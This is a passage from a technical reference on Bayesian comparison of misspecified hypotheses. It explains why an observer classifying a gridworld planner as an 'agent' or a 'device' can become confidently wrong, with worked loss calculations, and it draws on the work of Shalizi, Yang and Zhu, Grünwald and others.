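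All these results assume independent observations, but a planner's moves are not independent, because each one changes the situation for the next. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) drops the assumption, and one of its examples is a process that no hypothesis in the class reproduces exactly. To apply its theorem to a planner, we can treat each observation and action together as one data point. All the hypotheses make the same assumption about the observations, so the observation probabilities cancel when we compare hypotheses.

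Apart from technicalities, the theorem needs three kinds of conditions. The most important is that every hypothesis has a stable divergence rate, meaning that its average extra loss converges to a limit as data accumulate. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past likelihood were no guide to future results.

At least some hypotheses must also have a finite rate. A hypothesis has an infinite rate if it gives zero probability to something that keeps happening. The gridworld observer meets this condition because averaging over epsilon and adding one to every count keep all its predicted probabilities above zero.

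The remaining conditions limit the prior weight on hypotheses whose quality takes a long time to show. Suppose the observer includes, for every possible sequence of actions, the hypothesis "the system will repeat this sequence for ever". At any moment one of these hypotheses fits the past perfectly. It will probably fail soon, but by then another will fit the longer record. To stop such hypotheses from dominating, the prior weight on the badly behaved part of the class has to shrink exponentially over time, at more than twice the divergence rate of the best hypothesis, so the requirement is stricter when the best hypothesis is worse. The averages also have to converge quickly enough on the rest of the class, an assumption that Shalizi calls "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to check. These conditions depend on the true process as well as the prior, so an observer who doesn't know the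 true process can't verify them.

If these conditions hold, the posterior probability of a group of hypotheses goes to zero whenever the group's lowest divergence rate is higher than that of the closest hypotheses. Under a slightly stronger condition, it falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between those two divergence rates.

### Planners that learn or change strategy

The theorem still holds under many kinds of change. If a planner practises for 10,000 steps and then stops learning, the practice period adds a fixed amount to each hypothesis's total loss, and its effect on the long-run average shrinks to zero. If the planner alternates between two strategies every 100 steps, each hypothesis's average loss settles between its values for the two strategies. If the planner randomly chooses a cautious or an aggressive style at the start and keeps to it, the rates depend on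 the choice, which Shalizi's framework allows. The observer then reaches a definite verdict in each run, but may reach different verdicts about the same planner in different runs.

The stability condition fails when the changes never average out. In an invented example, a planner alternates between two strategies, and each phase lasts twice as long as the one before (1 step, 2 steps, 4 steps and so on). Suppose the evidence favors "agent" by 0.1 nats per step under one strategy and "device" by 0.1 nats per step under the other. After 1,023 steps the total favors one classification by about 34 nats, and after 2,047 steps it favors the other by about 68. The observer keeps switching between the two classifications indefinitely, and is nearly certain each time.

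A planner that steadily improves causes a milder problem. It might start at about the level the observer's goal hypotheses assume, so that the log-odds shift toward "agent" by 0.1 nats per step for 10,000 steps. If it then becomes better than those hypotheses assume, and the log-odds shift back toward "device" at the same rate, the observer will go on answering "agent" for nearly another 10,000 steps, because Bayes' rule gives old behaviour the same weight as new.

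A system that changes goals can also violate the requirement on prior weight. Under the switching prior that Orseau and colleagues use, a change of goal is less probable the later it comes. If a triangle tours the balloons forever, switching to a new one every 100 steps, the negative log prior probability of the correct sequence of goals averages about 0.09 nats per step over the first 10,000 steps and 0.14 over the first million, and it keeps rising slowly. The observer has the right hypothesis on its list in a sense, but the prior weight on it shrinks too fast for the evidence to make up the difference.

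An observer can avoid most of these difficulties if the planner plays many separate games and remembers nothing between them. Each whole game then counts as one independent observation, and the older theorems apply.

### Why the side with the closest member wins

The agent-device test compares two mixtures, while the argument above was about two single hypotheses. For finite classes the gap is easy to close. Let $d^*$ be the device hypothesis with the lowest divergence rate and $w_{d^*}$ its prior weight. The mixture's probability for the observed actions is at least the contribution of $d^*$ alone. It is also an average, so it can't exceed the highest probability that any single device gave them. In terms of log loss,

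$$\min_d L_d\;\le\;L_{M_d}\;\le\;L_{d^*}+\ln\frac{1}{w_{d^*}} .$$

After division by $T$, both ends tend to the average loss of $d^*$, so the mixture must do so too. The same holds for the goal side and its best member $g^*$, which gives

$$\frac1T\ln\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}\;\longrightarrow\;h_{d^*}-h_{g^*}.$$

In the long run, the observer classifies the system as an agent if the best of its wrong goals is closer to the planner's policy than the best of its wrong devices is. The number of hypotheses on each side and their average quality make no difference. If three of the four goals in the gridworld are useless, the agent side loses at most $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats, over the whole trajectory.

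The posterior may take a long time to settle on the closest hypothesis, however. Device tables with some randomness form an infinite class, and the observer has to learn their entries, which carries a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose that a system visits all 24 contexts equally often and always takes the same action in each. By the counting rule, the penalty for learning the table is about 229 nats over 1,000 steps and 557 nats over 100,000, so the average per step falls from 0.23 nats to less than 0.006. For a goal hypothesis, the observer has to learn only the error rate, so the device side can contain the closest hypothesis and still trail for thousands of steps.

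### Certainty between equally wrong models

If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the limit above is zero, but the posterior still tends to favour one of them strongly. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) demonstrates this with a fair coin. An observer considers only two models, one with a probability of heads of 0.4 and one with 0.6, and starts with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A difference of 12 puts one model's posterior probability above 0.99, and the typical difference after 1,000 tosses is about 32.

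The posterior therefore falls between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27 per cent of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 8.8 per cent with 10,000, 2.8 per cent with 100,000 and 0.9 per cent with a million. In the limit, the observer becomes certain of 0.4 in half the datasets and of 0.6 in the other half, although neither value fits the coin better than the other.

This posterior correctly reflects how well each model predicted the past tosses. If a dataset has 40 more heads than tails, the 0.6 model predicted those tosses better. That is no reason to expect it to predict future tosses better, because the next thousand tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to favour either model.

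Small differences in quality also produce false certainty. When the models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, the 0.42 model is closer to the fair coin, and its posterior approaches 1 as the tosses accumulate. But at 1,000 tosses, the worse model has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of datasets. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They find posteriors this high for the worse model in more than 1 per cent of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

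The better model's average lead grows in proportion to $T$, while random fluctuations in the lead grow with $\sqrt T$. In this example, the lead grows by an average of 0.0074 nats per toss, and the standard deviation of a single toss's contribution is 0.36 nats. After 1,000 tosses, the lead averages 7.4 nats with a standard deviation of 11.5. If the lead grows by an average of $\Delta$ per step and each step's contribution has standard deviation $s$, the average lead matches its standard deviation only after about $(s/\Delta)^2$ steps, which is about 2,400 here, and halving $\Delta$ for the same $s$ quadruples that number.

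Yang and Zhu sort comparisons between equally good models by what the posterior does in very large datasets:

- In the *good* case it settles at one sensible value. This happens when the models are identical or overlap around the best-fitting value. If one model allows any bias between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other any bias at all, a fair coin leads to a posterior of 5/6 for the narrower model.
- In the *bad* case it varies from one dataset to the next and never settles. An example is an accurate balance judged by two models, one of which assumes an unknown negative bias and the other an unknown positive one. The best-fitting bias is zero in both, so in the limit they make the same predictions. Yang and Zhu call such models *indistinct*.
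- In the *ugly* case it goes to 0 or 1, as with the coin models 0.4 and 0.6. This happens when the models are equally wrong and *distinct*, meaning that they make different predictions even at their best-fitting settings.

A goal and a reactive table usually predict different actions somewhere, so they are distinct hypotheses. If a capable planner is about equally far from both, the observer will probably report a confident answer that depends on which stretch of behaviour it happened to see. The thermostat is an exception, because its goal description and its device description can predict exactly the same actions. Neither then fits the data better, but the posterior can still favour the one with fewer free parameters to learn. Yang and Zhu compare models with equally many free parameters, whereas a goal hypothesis in the gridworld has one and a full table has 72. Between indistinct hypotheses,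 the posterior would therefore drift slowly towards "agent".

Adding the fair coin to the list of hypotheses solves the coin problem, but the true model isn't always available to add. Yang and Zhu discuss the charge that such results are "user error", meaning that Bayes' rule is not at fault and the user should have included the true model. They work on evolutionary trees, where the models of how DNA changes are still wrong after decades of refinement. In one of their simulations the true tree was the least wrong option, yet with sequences of 10,000 sites the method gave more than 99 per cent support to a wrong tree in 16.6 per cent of datasets. The advice to include the true model helps even less when someone is watching a capable planner, because the observer can't write down the true policy.

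### What makes overconfidence worse

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same problem in published research. They re-examined an influential comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received a posterior of 0.99. They made 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original data (the *bootstrap*). Only 35 per cent of these datasets gave any version a posterior above 0.99, and those apparently conclusive results were spread over five versions. A brain-imaging study of 25 people had given a posterior of 1.00 to one region as the place where speech signals enter a three-region network. Resampling the participants sometimes gave conclusive support to another region.

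To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues worked out how much the log odds vary from dataset to dataset when both models are linear regressions with the same assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$. If the true noise variance is $\sigma_*^2$, the variance of the log odds (with equal priors) is

$$\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert^2 .$$

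Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the closest approximations to the truth the two models can give, and $\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert^2$ measures the flexibility they don't share. Overconfidence is therefore likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, and when both underestimate how variable the data are. The formula has no term for how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more in their errors.

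The formula is for regression, so it applies to the agent-device test only by analogy. The analogy gives reason for concern, because devices and goals are chosen to be different kinds of explanation, and the 72 free parameters of a table have no counterpart on the goal side. Learning epsilon keeps the observer from underestimating how often the system departs from the predicted action, but it doesn't protect against departures that come in runs, as they would if a planner spent ten steps on a detour that the observer can't understand. If the steps in each run of ten all favour the same side by the same amount, the lead has ten times the variance it would have with independent steps, so the observer needs about ten times as much behaviour before its verdict is reliable.

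### When the closest hypothesis never wins

In the cases so far, the posterior has always eventually concentrated on the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford (2004) proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that it may not do so when the class of hypotheses is infinite. They study rules that answer yes or no to each input. To apply Bayes' theorem, they assume that each rule errs at some constant unknown rate and put a prior on that rate. The epsilon-greedy formula treats goals in the same way.

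The construction has one good rule and an infinite list of bad ones. In an example with numbers chosen to fit this construction, the good rule errs on 20 per cent of inputs. The bad rules are always right on easy inputs and give random answers on hard ones. Since 70 per cent of inputs are hard, each bad rule errs on 35 per cent. The good rule is also the closest hypothesis in KL divergence.

After 100 inputs, about 70 of them hard, any particular bad rule has a perfect record with probability $2^{-70}$. But the list is infinite, and one of the first $2^{70}$ or so rules has probably been right every time. If the prior falls off slowly, roughly as $1/k$ for the $k$th rule, this lucky rule loses about 70 bits to its prior and none to errors, while the good rule loses about 72 bits to errors. The lucky rule therefore has the higher posterior probability. It soon begins to fail, but by then another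 rule further down the list has a perfect record, and apart from smaller terms the margin over the good rule grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

The posterior therefore stays on bad rules for ever, even if the good rule starts with a prior probability of 0.99. In the worst case covered by the proof, an observer who could have had an error rate of 20 per cent ends up with almost 36 per cent. Grünwald and Langford also describe a simple method that does find the good rule, so lack of data is not the cause. The method adds a penalty based on each rule's prior to that rule's observed error rate, then chooses the rule with the lowest score. In this example the lucky rule would score about 0.49 and the good rule about 0.20.

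The failure can occur only if the hypothesis class is infinite, sufficiently rich and not closed under averaging, so it cannot occur with the gridworld's four goals. It might occur if an observer extended them to an unlimited list of goals, unless the list became rich enough to contain the true policy.

The proof uses an artificial problem, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. The main experiments involved predicting a number from up to 50 or 100 inputs, only four of which mattered. Half the data points were noisy, and in the other half the inputs and the outcome were all exactly zero, so any reasonable model predicted them perfectly. The models, however, assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. Standard Bayesian inference put most of its probability on models with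 far too many inputs and predicted badly, although it did very well on data with constant noise. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a survey of a closely related method, reaches the same conclusion. With finitely many models, the method eventually favours the best one, but it may favour arbitrarily bad ones at fairly large sample sizes.

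Goal hypotheses with a constant epsilon are wrong in much the same way. In a maze, a planner's steps along a corridor are easy to predict because there is only one sensible way to go, so its departures from the observer's predictions will occur mostly at the junctions.

These failures also weaken the rule that the side with the closest member wins. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the problem to *hypercompression*, their term for a mixture having a much lower log loss than the best single hypothesis in it. Shalizi describes the benign version, in which averaging wrong models improves predictions because they make different mistakes. In a finite class the advantage can't last, because the mixture never beats whichever member has done best so far and that member eventually stays the same, but in an infinite class it can keep changing. The agent-device test compares the log losses of whole mixtures,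 so a side with a huge variety of mediocre hypotheses could beat a side that contains the closest one.

### Giving each observation less weight

A common repair is to raise every likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, often called the *learning rate*. For a hypothesis $k$ with prior weight $w_k$ that gave the observed actions a probability of $k(y\mid x)$, the *generalised posterior* is

$$P_\eta(k\mid y,x)\;\propto\; w_k\;k(y\mid x)^{\eta}.$$

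With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the observer ignores the data. With $\eta=0.5$, two observations count as much as one does under Bayes' rule. Applied to the final comparison between the two mixtures, this lowers the odds for the run to the magenta balloon from 940 to 1 to about 31 to 1. With equal priors, the same mixture stays ahead for any positive $\eta$, so this use of the repair changes only the confidence of the verdict.

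Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the learning rate $\eta$ by trying a range of values on the data. In one version, it predicts each observation from the earlier ones by drawing a single hypothesis from the generalised posterior, and chooses the $\eta$ with the lowest total expected loss. Because it scores single hypotheses instead of their mixture, it doesn't reward hypercompression. In their regression experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and only slightly worse when they were right. In an illustration with 100 data points, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4. Learning $\eta$ by Bayes' rule did not work nearly as well.

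Jewson reviews several other methods. Some match the spread of the posterior to the variation estimated by the bootstrap, and others choose $\eta$ so that the observer's intervals contain the closest parameter value as often as they should. If a hypothesis has several parameters, one learning rate generally can't give all of them the right amount of uncertainty.

A fixed learning rate also only delays polarisation. With $\eta=0.1$, the posterior of the observer of the fair coin lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in nearly every dataset of 1,000 tosses, but in only about 9 per cent of datasets of a million tosses. To prevent polarisation altogether, $\eta$ would have to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, and the observer would then take much longer to recognise a real difference.

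Jewson also describes a more drastic change, which is to replace log loss with another measure of error. This can change which hypothesis counts as closest. If the observer counts wrong predictions, for example, hypotheses A and B from the earlier example tie, because both make "left" the more likely action and are wrong on a fifth of steps. Other losses still use the probabilities but limit the penalty for giving a very low probability to something that happens. These losses have no natural scale, so the observer still has to decide how much each observation should count.

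## How do we work out which wrong hypothesis is closest?

The closest hypothesis is the one with the lowest KL divergence rate. Calculating that rate directly requires the true policy, which the observer can't write down, but the observer can still rank the hypotheses by their long-run loss per step. Shalizi notes that this loss is normally the hypothesis's divergence rate plus the entropy rate of the true process, which no hypothesis can avoid. Since the entropy rate is the same for every hypothesis, the one with the lowest long-run loss is also the closest.

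If the planner is deterministic, the unavoidable loss is zero and the loss of each hypothesis equals its divergence rate.

### Three formulas

The losses are easy to calculate when a system has four actions and exactly one is best for a given goal in each state. (The later discussion of noise covers states with several best actions.) The formulas and worked example below are this reference's own, but they use the hypotheses that Orseau and colleagues define. They assume that the relevant frequencies approach fixed values in the long run.

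The noise hypothesis gives every action a probability of 1/4, so it loses

$$\ell_{\text{noise}}=\ln 4=1.386\text{ nats}$$

on every step, whatever the system does.

A goal hypothesis divides the actions into the best one and the other three. With error rate $\epsilon$, it loses $-\ln(1-\epsilon)$ when the system takes the best action and $-\ln(\epsilon/3)$ when it takes another. If the match rate is $p$, the average loss is

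$$-p\ln(1-\epsilon)-(1-p)\ln\epsilon+(1-p)\ln 3 .$$

The observer learns $\epsilon$ from the behaviour, and the value that minimises this loss is $\epsilon=1-p$. Substituting it gives

$$\ell_{\text{goal}}=H(p)+(1-p)\ln 3,\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-no event with probability $p$. It measures the uncertainty about whether the system will take the best action. The second term measures the uncertainty about which of the other three actions it will take when it doesn't.

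Learning $\epsilon$ can reduce the observer's loss. For a match rate of 0.6, the formula gives a loss of 1.112 nats per step when the observer learns $\epsilon$. An observer who fixed the error rate at 0.1 would lose 1.424 nats per step, which is worse than guessing.

The device side uses a table with one row of action probabilities for each context. Let $q(c)$ be the share of steps that the system spends in context $c$, and $q(a\mid c)$ the share of those steps on which it takes action $a$. The best possible row copies these frequencies, and the table then loses

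$$\ell_{\text{device}}=-\sum_c q(c)\sum_a q(a\mid c)\ln q(a\mid c).$$

This is the *conditional entropy* of the action given the context, or the average uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the context.

Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, tested tables of this kind on data that no such table could have produced. One of their sources repeatedly emits either a 0 or a pair of 1s, with equal probability, so its 1s always come in even-length blocks. A table that uses only the last symbol can't distinguish the first 1 of a pair from the second. Bayesian inference still settled on the right frequencies, with 0 following a 1 a quarter of the time and 1 following a 0 half the time. By the formula above, this table's expected log loss is 0.606 nats per symbol. The source's own randomness accounts for 0.462 of that, and the remaining 0.144 is the table's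 divergence rate.

Noise can never be closer than the best agent hypothesis or the best device hypothesis, because each side includes a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as noise. For devices, it is a table whose rows are all (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). For agents, it is a goal with an error rate of 3/4.

The goal side can beat the table in the long run only if its best action depends on something that the contexts omit. If the context always determined the best action, the goal hypothesis would itself be a table, with probability $1-\epsilon$ on one action in each row and $\epsilon/3$ on each of the other three, and the best table would do at least as well. The gridworld's goal hypotheses can win because they use the triangle's position, which the contexts omit.

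### Why a deterministic planner can look random to the table

Imagine a triangle that plans its routes on a full map and never acts at random. One of its contexts is "empty cell ahead, last move was right", and it meets this context equally often in ten different cells. In seven of the cells it carries on to the right. In one it turns up, in another it turns down, and in the last it goes back to the left because it has finished an errand there. Its choice in each cell is always the same, but the table doesn't know which cell the triangle is in. The best row it can have for this context is 0.7 for "right" and 0.1 for each of the other actions, which has an entropy of

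$$-0.7\ln0.7-3\times0.1\ln0.1=0.940\text{ nats}.$$

Someone who knew both the context and the cell would lose nothing, so the whole 0.940 nats is information about the action that is missing from the context but present in the cell.

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) describes the general effect, in which regularities that an observer misses appear as randomness. One of its examples is a completely predictable sequence that repeats the block 1010111011101110 forever. In each block, 11 of the 16 symbols are 1s, and an observer who knows only these proportions loses 0.621 nats per symbol. Remembering the last symbol reduces the loss to 0.474 nats, because a 0 is always followed by a 1 but a 1 can be followed by either symbol. The observer must remember the last 12 symbols to reduce the loss to zero.

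More context isn't always enough, because the observer must also be able to compute the action from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise using pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a much longer string. An observer with unlimited computing power is uncertain only about the seed, so for that observer the string contains no more entropy than the seed does. The paper defines *time-bounded entropy* as the part of the data that remains unpredictable to the best model that can run within a given time. It proves that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the generator's output has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as a truly random string of the same length. Randomness defined this way depends on the observer's computing power as well as on what the observer sees.

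Pseudorandom generators are an extreme case. Finzi and colleagues also discuss Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. An observer who can't simulate the whole grid can still learn to recognise the moving objects that emerge in it and predict how they behave. A weak observer of a planner may also find regularities it can use.

### A worked example

Suppose every row of the table, like the one above, gives one action a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, though the action at 0.7 may differ from row to row. The average log loss is then 0.940 nats per step for the device hypothesis and 1.386 for the noise hypothesis. The goal hypothesis's loss depends only on its match rate.

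| Match rate | Goal loss per step (nats) | Closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.720 | goal |
| 0.70 | 0.940 | goal and device tie |
| 0.60 | 1.112 | device |
| 0.30 | 1.380 | device |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | device (goal ties with noise) |
| 0 | 1.099 | device |

The goal hypothesis has a match rate of 0.60, so it predicts the right action far more often than guessing would, and it scores 0.274 nats per step higher than the noise hypothesis. The device hypothesis scores another 0.172 nats per step higher, so the odds favoring it over the goal hypothesis eventually grow by a factor of about 1.19 per step. The goal hypothesis is favored in the long run only if its match rate exceeds 0.70.

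The threshold equals the largest number in the rows because every row has the same shape as an epsilon-greedy prediction, with one likely action and three equally unlikely ones. Rows with a different shape can give a different threshold. For example, if each row were (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), the device hypothesis would have a loss of only 0.611 nats, and the goal hypothesis would need a match rate above about 0.84 to have a lower loss.

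At a match rate of 0.30, the goal hypothesis gains only 0.006 nats per step over the noise hypothesis. This gain first has to make up for the penalty of learning $\epsilon$ and picking one goal out of four, so the goal hypothesis needs about 600 steps on average to overtake noise.

In the last row of the table, a system that never takes the best action is easier to predict than one that takes it a quarter of the time, because ruling out one action leaves only three possibilities and a log loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$. Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1, so this predictability counts in favour of their goal side. In principle, an observer could report "agent" because a triangle consistently avoids the best move towards a balloon. In this example, avoidance isn't enough for the goal side to win, because 1.099 is still higher than the device side's 0.940.

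### The cost of free parameters

These are long-run losses. Shorter runs add the extra loss from learning the table's 72 free numbers (three in each of 24 rows) or, for a goal, only $\epsilon$.

Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, give the standard result that, for independent data and a model with one free parameter, a Bayesian mixture loses about $\frac12\ln n$ nats more over $n$ observations than the best single parameter setting, plus a constant. With $k$ parameters, the extra loss is usually $\frac{k}{2}\ln n$. Under mild conditions, it is the same whether or not the model contains the true distribution. Forecasters who instead predict each observation from a single best-guess setting can have a larger extra loss when the model is wrong. The gridworld's counting rule avoids this problem because it is equivalent to a Bayesian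 mixture with a uniform prior.

In the worked example, the device is closest when the match rate is 0.60, but its 72 parameters put it behind at first. The closed-form probabilities in the 2018 paper are accurate enough to show when it catches up. If the system has visited a context $m$ times and taken the four actions $n_1,\dots,n_4$ times, the device mixture gives those actions a probability of

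$$\frac{3!\;n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!\,n_4!}{(m+3)!}.$$

Take 240 steps, with ten visits to each of the 24 contexts, and draw the actions in each context independently from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The expected loss for one context is

$$\ln\frac{13!}{3!}-\mathbb{E}[\ln n_1!]-3\,\mathbb{E}[\ln n_2!]=20.760-8.670-3\times0.281=11.248,$$

where $n_1$ counts the common action and $n_2$ is the count for one of the rare ones. Over all 24 contexts, the device side loses 269.95 nats on average.

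For the goal side, let $K$ be the number of matches, which averages 144 out of 240. The formula for a single goal, plus $\ln 4$ for its prior weight of 1/4, gives an expected loss of

$$96\ln3+\ln241+\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\binom{240}{K}\right]+\ln4=105.47+5.48+158.08+1.39=270.42 .$$

This calculation ignores the small contribution that the other three goals may make. The two sides are nearly equal, so the expected crossover is near 240 steps. Repeating the calculation for shorter and longer runs shows how the lead switches from one side to the other.

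| Steps | Device loss | Goal loss | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 118.27 | 109.77 | goal by 8.50 |
| 240 | 269.95 | 270.42 | device by 0.47 |
| 480 | 511.38 | 537.75 | device by 26.37 |

The goal's average lead is largest around 96 steps. A lead of 8.5 nats means odds of about 5,000 to 1 for "agent", even though the evidence favors "device" in the long run.

These figures are averages. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the lead at 240 steps has a standard deviation of about 16 nats, so the crossover in a single run could come much earlier or later. Its expected timing also depends heavily on how close the two models are in long-run performance. With a match rate of 0.68 instead of 0.60, the device's long-run advantage falls to 0.038 nats per step, and the expected crossover moves to about 3,000 steps.

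van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, found the same pattern in real text and named it the *catch-up phenomenon*. They predicted Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, with one model that used only the previous character and another that used the previous two. Both had uniform priors like the gridworld's tables. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. From then on the richer model predicted better, but its total loss did not become the lower of the two until about character 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, Bayes' rule favoured the model that was currently making worse predictions.

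In the worked example, the table predicts better than the goal from about step 100, but the observer keeps favouring "agent" until about step 240. Van Erven and colleagues propose avoiding this delay by putting the prior on sequences of models, so that the observer can use one model early and another later. On the novel, this method began to follow the richer model almost as soon as that model predicted better. Orseau and colleagues use a similar switching prior to let a system change goals, but they don't apply it to the choice between agent and device.

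The published gridworld runs are short enough that the loss incurred during learning matters. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the device side's loss was 83.53 nats over 66 steps, or 1.27 per step, compared with a total of 91.5 nats for guessing, so the table had hardly begun to predict the triangle's moves. If one action was best at every step and the blue goal accounts for nearly all of the goal side's probability, the published goal loss of 72.04 nats implies a match rate of about 0.65. At that rate, the goal side's long-run loss would be 1.03 nats per step. A table with a conditional entropy below 1.03 would eventually have a lower total loss, but 66 steps are too few to show whether such a table exists.

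Giving the table more context lowers its entropy but adds parameters to learn. If there are four possible actions, a table that reacts to the last $k$ of them has $3\times4^k$ free parameters, or 3,072 for $k=5$. Strelioff and colleagues needed a memory of at least ten symbols to get close to the true entropy rate of their source, in which 1s come in pairs.

A device model that reacts to the right piece of context can lose much less than one with a long memory. Suppose the triangle moves through 50 open cells, its action depends only on the cell, and the device model's table reacts to position alone. After five visits to each cell (250 steps), the position table has lost 201 nats, and a goal with a match rate of 0.60 has lost about 282. The position table's long-run loss is zero. If the observer allowed devices to react to position, the verdict on this triangle would change permanently to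 "device", even if the match rate were 0.95.

### Where capability comes in

The planner's capability does not appear in any of the formulas. In the long run, the observer reports "agent" if

$$H(p)+(1-p)\ln3\;<\;\ell_{\text{device}}$$

for the best-fitting goal, and "device" if the inequality goes the other way. Capability can affect the label only by changing the match rate or the entropy that the context leaves.

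Better planning can raise or lower both numbers. As a planner stops making careless mistakes, it matches the observer's idea of the best action more often. If it then starts to find better moves than the observer can, its match rate falls again. Suppose the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60, which puts the goal hypothesis at 1.112, while the table's entropy stays at 0.940. The table is now the closer hypothesis, so the label changes from "agent" to "device" even though the system plans better. If the new moves also raise the table's entropy to 1.20, the goal remains closer and the label stays the same.

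The match rate and the entropy also depend on the situations in which the observer sees the planner. A planner might take the observer's best action on every corridor step but on only one in five junction steps. Its match rate would be 0.60 in a maze where half the steps are at junctions, but 0.92 in a maze where a tenth are, and in that second maze the goal hypothesis would have a loss of just 0.367 nats per step. An observer who watched only corridors would see a perfect match, and could not distinguish this planner from a much weaker one that also takes the best action in corridors.

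How the observer models mistakes also matters. In the first maze, a goal hypothesis with one error rate for the whole maze has a loss of 1.112 nats per step, compared with 0.940 for a device hypothesis. With separate error rates for corridors and junctions, the goal hypothesis has a loss of zero in corridors and 1.379 nats at junctions, or 0.690 on average. It would then fit better than the device hypothesis, even though the planner, goal and match rate are unchanged.

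## When is a capable planner classified as a device?

The closest thing to a direct test is a single trajectory in the 2018 paper. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green balloon. (According to the paper, the first balloon is magenta, but the step-by-step commentary fits blue better.) Orseau and colleagues scored the goal side twice on this run, once with hypotheses that keep the same goal throughout and once with the switching prior, which lets the goal change.

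### How the switching prior works

The observer gives each of the four goals a weight, starting at 1/4. After each action it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then keeps a share $t/(t+1)$ of each weight and divides the remaining $1/(t+1)$ equally among the four goals:

$$w_{t+1}(u)=\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{w_t(u)\,\pi_u(y_t)}{\sum_v w_t(v)\,\pi_v(y_t)}+\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac14 .$$

The last term keeps every goal's weight above zero. Suppose that after 19 steps the blue balloon has practically all the weight. The observer keeps 95 per cent of it there and shares the other 5 per cent equally among all four balloons, so green enters the next step with 1.25 per cent. The triangle then turns towards green, making moves that are wrong for the other three balloons. With an error rate of 0.05, each of these moves is 57 times as probable if the goal is green as if it is blue. Green's weight rises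 to 42 per cent after one such step and to 98 per cent after two.

Without the sharing, green would also have to make up its earlier deficit. If blue predicted the move and green did not on 15 of the first 19 steps, green would then need 15 steps of the opposite kind to catch up.

Orseau and colleagues average over 50 evenly spaced error rates, each with its own set of goal weights, because the integral over epsilon does not combine well with switching. The switching prior adds little loss when the system never changes its goal. The probability of no change in $t$ steps is $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac1{t+1}$, so the extra loss is at most $\ln(t+1)$, or 4.2 nats after 66 steps.

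On the goal-switching run, allowing switches reduces the goal side's loss by far more than that. Without switching, the goal side loses 92.1 nats, because much of the route counts as error whichever balloon it favours. The device side loses 64.5 nats, so by the odds formula "device" would win by about a trillion to 1. With switching, the goal side loses only 30.3 nats, and "agent" wins by about 700 trillion to 1. The behaviour and the device hypotheses are the same in both comparisons.

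The observer would have the same trouble with a capable planner as with a triangle that switches goals. A planner that makes a detour to somewhere useful appears to abandon its goal if the observer doesn't know what the detour is for. The switching prior would help only if the detour leads to one of the four balloons.

### Copying a plan with more memory

To repair the goal-based models, someone had to realise that the triangle might change goals. The observer can improve the device models without that insight, by letting them react to more of the situation. For the goal-switching triangle, a table that reacts to position and to one extra bit, recording whether the triangle has turned back yet, could probably reproduce the whole route without referring to balloons.

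Shalizi analyses the *even process*, the source described earlier that emits either a 0 or a pair of 1s. Memory alone accounts for much of its behaviour. Emitting a pair is like carrying out a very short plan, because the process always finishes a pair it has started.

No table with a fixed memory captures this exactly. The observer can work out whether a pair is half finished only if the remembered symbols include a 0, from which it can count the 1s. A longer memory is less likely to contain only 1s, so the table's excess loss over the true process shrinks as the memory grows. The values below come from an illustrative calculation.

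| Symbols remembered | Contexts that can occur | Excess loss per symbol (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 232 | 0.0055 |
| 20 | 28,656 | 0.00017 |

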